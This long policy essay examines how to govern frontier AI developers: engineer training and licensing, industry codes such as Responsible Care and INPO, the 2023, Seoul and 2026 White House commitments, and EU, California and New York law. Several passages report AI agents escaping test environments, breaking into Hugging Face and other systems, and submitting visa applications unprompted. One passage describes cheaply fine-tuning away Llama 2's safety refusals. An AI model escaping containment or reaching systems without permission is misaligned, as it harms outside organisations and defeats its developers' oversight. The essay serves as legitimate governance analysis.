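This training succeeds where ethics courses struggle, probably in part because crews repeatedly practise a specific action under realistic conditions and regulators require airlines to provide the training. It probably also helps that a junior pilot who speaks up is doing what the airline has asked for. US aviation supports this with an anonymous reporting system for safety incidents, and NASA searches the reports for dangerous patterns. Warden's *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* proposes a similar system for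 software.

AI developers could borrow some of this. Drills might have taught the OpenAI staff who handled the June alert, before the Hugging Face break-in, to stop the test first and then investigate. They would have been less help to the employees whose warnings executives had already set aside.

### Licences and the power to refuse

A licence can give engineers some of the authority that a course cannot. Structural engineers put a personal stamp on the plans they approve, and Warden writes that they are directly responsible if a building collapses because of its design. California began requiring licences for civil engineers after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928, killing around 400 people. Where the law requires a stamp, an engineer can halt a project by withholding it. The engineers who advised against launching Challenger understood the danger but had no such veto.

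Warden notes that in software, an executive can overrule engineers who object and replace any who resign, with no consequences for the executive or the replacement. Under a licensing law, the replacement would also need a licence and would accept the same liability. The law helps only if nearly all licensed engineers would refuse, because the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If each engineer would refuse to sign an unsafe design 90% of the time, an executive who can ask ten of them has about a 65% chance of getting a signature. If fear of liability raised the refusal rate to 99%, the chance would fall to about 10%. Requiring engineers to disclose earlier refusals would reduce it further.

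Licensing all programmers looks impractical. Warden counts about two million software engineers in the United States, many of them self-taught, against some 200,000 civil engineers. He prefers voluntary accreditation and a norm that each project has one owner who can veto unsafe decisions. There has also been little demand for a licence. NCEES, which prepares the US licensing exams, dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 after only 81 candidates had taken it in six years. Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers is narrower, and a law could be narrower still by covering only those who approve the training or release of frontier models.

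Deciding what these engineers should sign would be harder. A structural engineer can compare a design with published loads and safety margins. No comparable standards exist for frontier models, so a signature would record little more than personal judgement. Cautious engineers might refuse to sign off on any model and lose their influence to more confident colleagues.

### Whether education must reach everyone

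Critics of education as a safeguard argue that it has to reach everyone, because one untrained or unwilling person can cause the harm. A rough calculation supports this argument for misuse. If 10,000 people were able to cause a disaster with AI, and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. A course that reached nine-tenths of them and worked perfectly would reduce it to about 10%. But if the number of people with the ability later grew tenfold, the chance would return to 63% even if the course still reached nine-tenths of them. A course is also unlikely to deter anyone who wants to do harm.

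Only a few companies have the money, computing power and rare skill to train a frontier model, and perhaps a few hundred people make the important decisions. A regulator could require all of them to take a course. People with rare skills also have some bargaining power. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse, although other contractors continued the work.

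The objection about numbers therefore fails for frontier developers, but the objection about unwilling people remains. These companies already employ many of the people who know most about the dangers. If Coxon is right that executives privately share the fear, more teaching about the risks would tell them little new. The group also stays small only while developers keep their models private, because people who have had no such teaching can use a published model.

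## Industry codes and voluntary commitments

A developer that takes expensive precautions can fall behind a rival that skips them. An industry code is meant to get rivals to accept the same rules, so that being careful doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Companies also know their technology better than officials do, can rewrite a code within weeks, and can agree on one across borders without waiting for a treaty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions another advantage: companies can try out different precautions and need not choose the ones that best protect them in court.

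Codes differ mostly in what happens to a company that ignores them. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of code | Who would notice a breach | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Often nobody, because the wording is vague | Very little |
| Specific promises with public disclosure | Journalists, researchers, customers | Embarrassment |
| Promises with an outside audit | An auditor with access to the company | A critical report |
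| Membership with the threat of expulsion | The industry body | Losing membership and whatever depends on it |
| Code with a government behind it | The industry body and a regulator | Fines or an order to stop |

A company can withdraw its statement of principles whenever it wants. After staff protested in 2018 against Google's work on a Pentagon drone project, the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025, and nobody had the power to penalise the company for doing so.

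### Why companies sign codes and then neglect them

Economists call the most familiar problem free-riding. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and a precaution costs each of them $10 million. Each company that takes it helps protect the industry's reputation, and that protection is worth $3 million to every company, including itself. If all ten take the precaution, each spends $10 million and gains $30 million. But a company that skips it while the other nine comply gains $27 million and pays nothing. Every company therefore does better by skipping it, whatever the others do, and if all of them skip it, none gains anything.

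A penalty can make skipping the precaution unprofitable. In the example, skipping it saves a company $10 million and costs it $3 million, so a penalty above $7 million makes it cheaper to comply if every offender is caught. If inspectors catch only half, the penalty has to exceed $14 million. A code without inspections or penalties depends on companies acting against their own financial interest.

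Symbolic adoption is harder for outsiders to spot. A company signs the code, appoints a committee and publishes a report, while its engineers work much as before. Its managers may believe they comply, especially if the code is vague. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

An industry code with few requirements can suffer from adverse selection. Companies with bad records have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they will be especially keen to join. Customers and officials may then trust the companies they should watch most closely, and careful companies have less reason to stay because the label no longer sets them apart.

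### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The gas killed thousands of people, and public trust in the whole chemical industry fell. In 1988 the US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. However, they assessed their own progress, the association kept each company's results confidential, and in the early years it expelled no members for falling short.

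Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on about 3,600 US plants from 1987 to 1996, when federal law already required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release. They could then see whether members' plants were cleaner than comparable ones, and whether they improved faster.

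Members' plants were dirtier than comparable plants outside the programme, as adverse selection predicts, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. Emissions were falling across the industry at the time, so anyone who looked only at members' totals would have seen progress and might have credited the code.

Companies chose whether to join, so members might have done even worse outside the programme. But dirty plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make, so their slow progress is harder to excuse. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for the choice to join, and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with statistically similar plants.

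The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that participation made them about 69% less likely. A plausible reason is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its staff, whereas pollution harms people who live nearby. If so, codes work best where companies already bear much of the harm. An AI developer would lose a great deal if somebody stole its model, but it would bear only a tiny share of the damage from an engineered virus.

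### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the standard example of a code that worked. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it threatened the business of every company that ran a reactor, because a frightened public was unlikely to tell good operators from bad ones. The industry founded INPO that December, and every US company with a nuclear plant joined.

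The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title describes this shared fate. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and looks for weaknesses. INPO grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a meeting. An executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues whose companies would suffer if that plant failed. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. If these pressures fail, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant.

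INPO sometimes needed that last resort. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company changed little until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board of directors, and the top executives left.

A typical US reactor shut down automatically and without warning about seven times in 1980, and about once a year a decade later. The commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO does not deserve all the credit for the drop. Both INPO and the commission also failed to catch at least one very serious problem in time. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

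Frontier developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. They are few, they know each other, and an accident at one company can bring new rules for all. But most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies and lost no customers by sharing what they had learned. AI developers sell competing products, and a detailed report on how a model escaped its test environment might reveal how the company builds its models. INPO's inspectors also knew fairly well what a safe control room looked like.

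### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to share information about risks and to do red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made content, report publicly on what models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

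The July 2023 commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then released. Read literally, they placed no obligations on a company that signed but stayed slightly behind the leaders. The September version instead compared new models with each company's own most advanced model.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken from the text. They gave each of the 16 companies a one on an indicator if its own publications gave enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described, and a zero otherwise. The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

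Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This commitment had three indicators, each worth one point: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. The other five companies together earned eight of their 15 possible points, so they documented only about half of what they had promised.

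Wang and colleagues counted only what companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not news reports, leaks or outside analysis. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. This matters most for model weights, because developers have strong commercial reasons to protect them and good security reasons not to explain how. Some signatories also hardly develop models and had few weights to protect. The 17% score is therefore good evidence that the public could not check the promise to protect weights, but much weaker evidence that companies broke it.

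The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. Membership may have encouraged better conduct, but large companies with big safety teams are also more likely to join and to publish. A company may also have scored well because it promised things it already did or planned to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it. The White House had set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their 2023 promises.

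### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made more specific promises, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and how the company would keep the risk below it. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

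The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 are among the 20 Seoul signatories, whose deadline had passed ten months earlier. The missing signatories include the Chinese companies, such as Zhipu AI.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that 17 companies in China, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed national safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories promised to test models before release and throughout their use. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how well this promise is working either.

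The number of published frameworks is also a poor measure of their quality. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but released it only in August. The finished version let xAI deploy a system that maintained "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on one test of lying under pressure. A company can satisfy the Seoul requirement to set a threshold by choosing one that its models will easily meet.

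Companies and critics also disagree about what the promises require. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a report on its safety testing some weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The dispute ended there because there was no agreed timetable for reporting and no one to rule on whether Google had complied.

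### Safety frameworks and how companies revise them

Safety frameworks sometimes change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Its framework called for those safeguards, and the company applied them before it was certain they were necessary. Outside critics can also hold a company to a written threshold, which they can't do with a general promise to be careful.

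A company that makes a voluntary commitment can also rewrite it. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its framework so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since such insiders are extremely hard to stop. Even so, it was deciding how strict its own rules should be while under pressure to release a model.

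Several frameworks make a developer's commitments depend partly on what its competitors do. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without adequate protection, arguing that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

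In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee suitable safeguards in advance. Its new framework instead separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports, and said it would consider a delay if it were leading the race and saw a significant danger of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

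There is a serious case for these clauses. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful companies. Publishing a clause also warns outsiders that a promise is conditional, which is more honest than dropping the promise without notice. But each company's safeguards then depend on the conduct of the least careful one. If one developer releases a dangerous model without protection, competition may push several others to relax their own rules at the same time. Customers who counted on many separate frameworks would then lose them together, which is a common-cause failure.

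### The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models that got beyond their test environments.

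Under the accord each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

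These layers address some of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The two employees who worried about poor monitoring had written to executives who had a release date to meet. A board committee would have given them, or the internal team, someone else to tell. The accord is less realistic about technology. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it as saying that companies should make sure none of their models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but no developer yet knows how to ensure that.

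The accord contained no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards they set for themselves.

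Nobody has announced a penalty for missing these dates or breaking the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Asked about bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for deceiving consumers. The omission matters because a false public promise can count as deception, which is one of the few ways a voluntary commitment can have legal consequences.

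The government has since begun to watch the companies more closely. In October its task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said the immediate cause was an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force gives companies some reason to keep their promises, since it might recommend something harsher, but the threat is weak while the president opposes new AI laws. The accord does leave room for governments to turn its measures into law eventually.

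Supporters of self-regulation welcomed the accord with reservations. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), but says it leaves questions unanswered. Londoño was much more critical of a separate voluntary framework for testing AI models, which the White House completed in August and had still not released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Cato Institute statement *Cato’s Londoño*, Londoño argues that the framework's designers seem to have overlooked its purpose, and that it will reassure nobody if it is unpublished. The two judgements are consistent, because outsiders cannot embarrass a company for breaking a voluntary rule they cannot read.

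Others think that voluntary rules need something stronger behind them. Shortly before the accord, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made the general case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution. He stresses the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) responds to the accord itself and concludes that it will work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta partly answered such critics when he told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the companies would do more. INPO's history offers evidence for both sides, since the nuclear industry created a demanding system of its own, but with a powerful regulator already in place.

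### Who audits the auditors

The outside auditor is the accord's main advance on the 2023 commitments, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the text does not specify who is qualified, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or limit the audit to questions it expects to pass. Customers might then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. Desai's company sells such audits and would profit from strict rules about who may perform them, but anyone can check for these gaps in the accord's two pages.

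How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how honestly they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that changed this system for a randomly chosen group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

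The accord resembles the old system in Gujarat because each developer hires its own auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work. Concern for reputation may keep large audit firms more honest than it kept the small local ones in Gujarat. But checking an AI audit is harder than repeating a smoke measurement, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business ties, and independent reviews of audit quality. The Gujarat results suggest also requiring that someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor.

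### A standards body for AI

Under the accord, the six companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A more ambitious proposal would create a permanent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version could employ its own experts, choose the auditors and apply one set of standards to every developer. It would have nearly everything that Responsible Care lacked in its early years.

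In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) supports new forms of governance only where markets have clearly failed or legal uncertainty is holding back important work. American courts limit, on constitutional grounds, how much government power a private body may exercise. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A FINRA for AI would probably need a government agency above it with the power and expertise to review its most serious penalties.

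Large developers might also use such a body to write rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Giving outsiders a majority of the votes and exempting companies whose models pose little risk could reduce that danger. Giving the body real power without legislation would be harder. Stockbrokers obey FINRA because federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm has to stop dealing with the public. An AI developer expelled from a purely voluntary body could keep training models.

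## Legislation

A law binds companies that never agreed to it. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. But the AI Act, the law behind the code, still applies to every such model that Meta offers in the EU. A law also carries penalties that courts will enforce, and it can give officials the power to demand documents, test models themselves and punish companies that give false answers.

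Legislation can also solve the free-riding problem that weakens voluntary codes. In the earlier example, a law that made all ten companies take the precaution would leave each $20 million better off. This works only if legislators choose a precaution that helps and officials catch and punish the companies that skip it.

### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to reduce risk as well as report on it. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate its risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect it against theft.

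The code of practice, published in 2025, makes these broad duties more specific. It requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", although the Commission can dispute them. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

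On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand information and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it "request" that a developer mitigate a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses such a request faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets that maximum at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

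California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. Developers may not stop employees from disclosing serious dangers.

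Unlike a voluntary commitment, a safety framework under SB 53 is enforceable. But the company still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic relaxed its security rules eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. SB 53 was not yet in force, but it would have allowed this change as long as Anthropic published and explained it.

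New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it resembles California's law in requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill's broad obligations, which she said were imposed "without adequate specificity", and that legislators agreed to align it with California's law. But the final version gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules.

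| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to make models safer | Yes, developers must mitigate systemic risks | Only to follow their own framework | Only to follow their own framework |
| Main disclosures | Documents and incident reports to officials | Public framework and model reports, incident reports to the state | Public framework, filings and incident reports to the state |
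| Power to have a model withdrawn | Yes, from the EU market | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ greatly. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales for any company, whereas a company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 18 minutes. A developer that broke SB 53 many times could owe more and would also suffer bad publicity, but the fine alone is unlikely to affect when it releases a model.

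### Where laws fall short

Legislation usually lags behind technology. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The power to enforce them took effect more than five years after the proposal, and by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

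Numbers written into a law can also go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one could take about 3×10^24 in five years, well below the EU threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Broad duties with a code that officials can revise are less likely to become obsolete than precise technical rules, but companies have more room to argue about what the duties mean.

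Regulators also know less than the companies they oversee. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers were due to take effect. Officials therefore depend on developers to tell them when something goes wrong. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

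But without a law, officials would know even less. The Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers, which a journalist or a voluntary auditor cannot do. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks sufficient political backing, resources and technical expertise. A government could fix much of this by spending more, although it would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

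An industry can gain too much influence over its regulators, which economists call regulatory capture, or over a law before it passes. California's SB 53 became considerably weaker as it moved through the legislature. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal models confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Amendments to New York's RAISE Act reduced its maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

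Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the amendments that weakened SB 53. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet as opposing the bill unless it was amended, and Anthropic as supporting it. But Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Legislators therefore had their own reason to settle for something he would sign, so the amendments don't prove industry capture.

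National borders limit all of these laws. The European Commission explains that the AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but a developer that stays out of that market can largely avoid the law. After the breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, the Commission had to ask whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A large market still gives a government influence abroad, because companies often find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The effect does not restrain a developer with no European customers, even though a virus designed with its model could still reach Europe.

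Governments can also repeal their own rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo, but legislators can weaken it. The European Commission proposed amendments to make compliance with the AI Act easier before some parts of the Act applied, and the official text of July 2026 contains amended provisions. The Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses its absence. The ability to change a law is also useful, since a badly designed rule could otherwise do harm for years.

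Many laws apply only after someone has been harmed. A late amendment to California's SB 53 narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, so an agent that escapes its test environment but injures nobody may go unreported. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses, and a law that excludes them misses warnings that come before anyone is hurt. The EU's rules are better in this respect because they require developers to assess risks in advance. But officials don't have to approve the assessment before a model goes on sale, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the model causes problems.

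### Models that companies keep to themselves

Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Hugging Face break-in is a hard case for the AI Act, because it happened during an internal test and the model with the broadest role was for internal use only. Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

The first argument against applying the Act to unreleased models rests on its exemptions. One, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", so whether it applies to unreleased models is a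 complex question.

The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading, since it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A critic could reply that this period is the lifecycle of a model that eventually reaches the market, so the duties may never arise for one that doesn't.

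The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system outside a laboratory. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside a laboratory and they reached the real world by accident, so their escape doesn't fit this definition well.

Other passages support the Commission. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model used only internally can fall outside the rules only if it poses no systemic risk and meets other conditions. To reconcile the provisions, Pistillo proposes that a company puts an AI system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff. The Act would apply from then on, but not to earlier testing or to a system developed and used solely for scientific research. On this reading, the Act would cover an unreleased system that writes a company's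 software every day, but it might not cover a research prototype in a test. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face could fairly be described as such a prototype.

California's SB 53 does not have this gap, because it expressly covers the risks of internal use. But it only requires companies to assess and manage those risks under their own frameworks and to send the state confidential summaries. It gives officials no power to stop an internal model. The AI Act allows regulators to have a model withdrawn from the market, but it may not cover internal models, and even if it does, withdrawal would not help with a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could instead require a developer to restrict a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problems.

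The dispute also affects which incidents officials hear about. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required that report but may not require reports of future incidents.

In August 2026 the Commission used its powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers about security and other matters, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab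 incidents* (2026) describes the cases as the first test of the new rules.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, it has only sent requests and is still assessing the replies. People familiar with the plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies can challenge any fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel it.

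A ruling that the exemption protects internal tests would let a developer keep its most dangerous models in-house and avoid the Act's duties until it decided to sell them. Those models could still reach the internet if containment failed. The opposite ruling might discourage safety researchers, who need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, by placing heavy obligations on every experiment. The EU could avoid both problems by exempting an experiment only while it remains contained.

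### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so regulators cannot take it back once people have copied it. They could order the developer to stop distributing it and hosting platforms to remove it, but a real recall would require finding every private copy. The only good time to regulate such a model is therefore before its weights are published.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have some gaps. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that providers of free open-source models are exempt from several documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must do the same testing and mitigation whether or not they publish the weights.

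A greater difficulty is that other people can change the model afterwards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train those refusals away. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports doing this to Meta's Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on one standard test. Llama 2 is weak by today's standards, but the method does not depend on the model's age.

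The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under EU guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model that took 3×10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge also reports that organisations have quickly made a material difference to an open model's capabilities with fairly little data. The high threshold spares thousands of small businesses needless paperwork, but the computing power used in a modification is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

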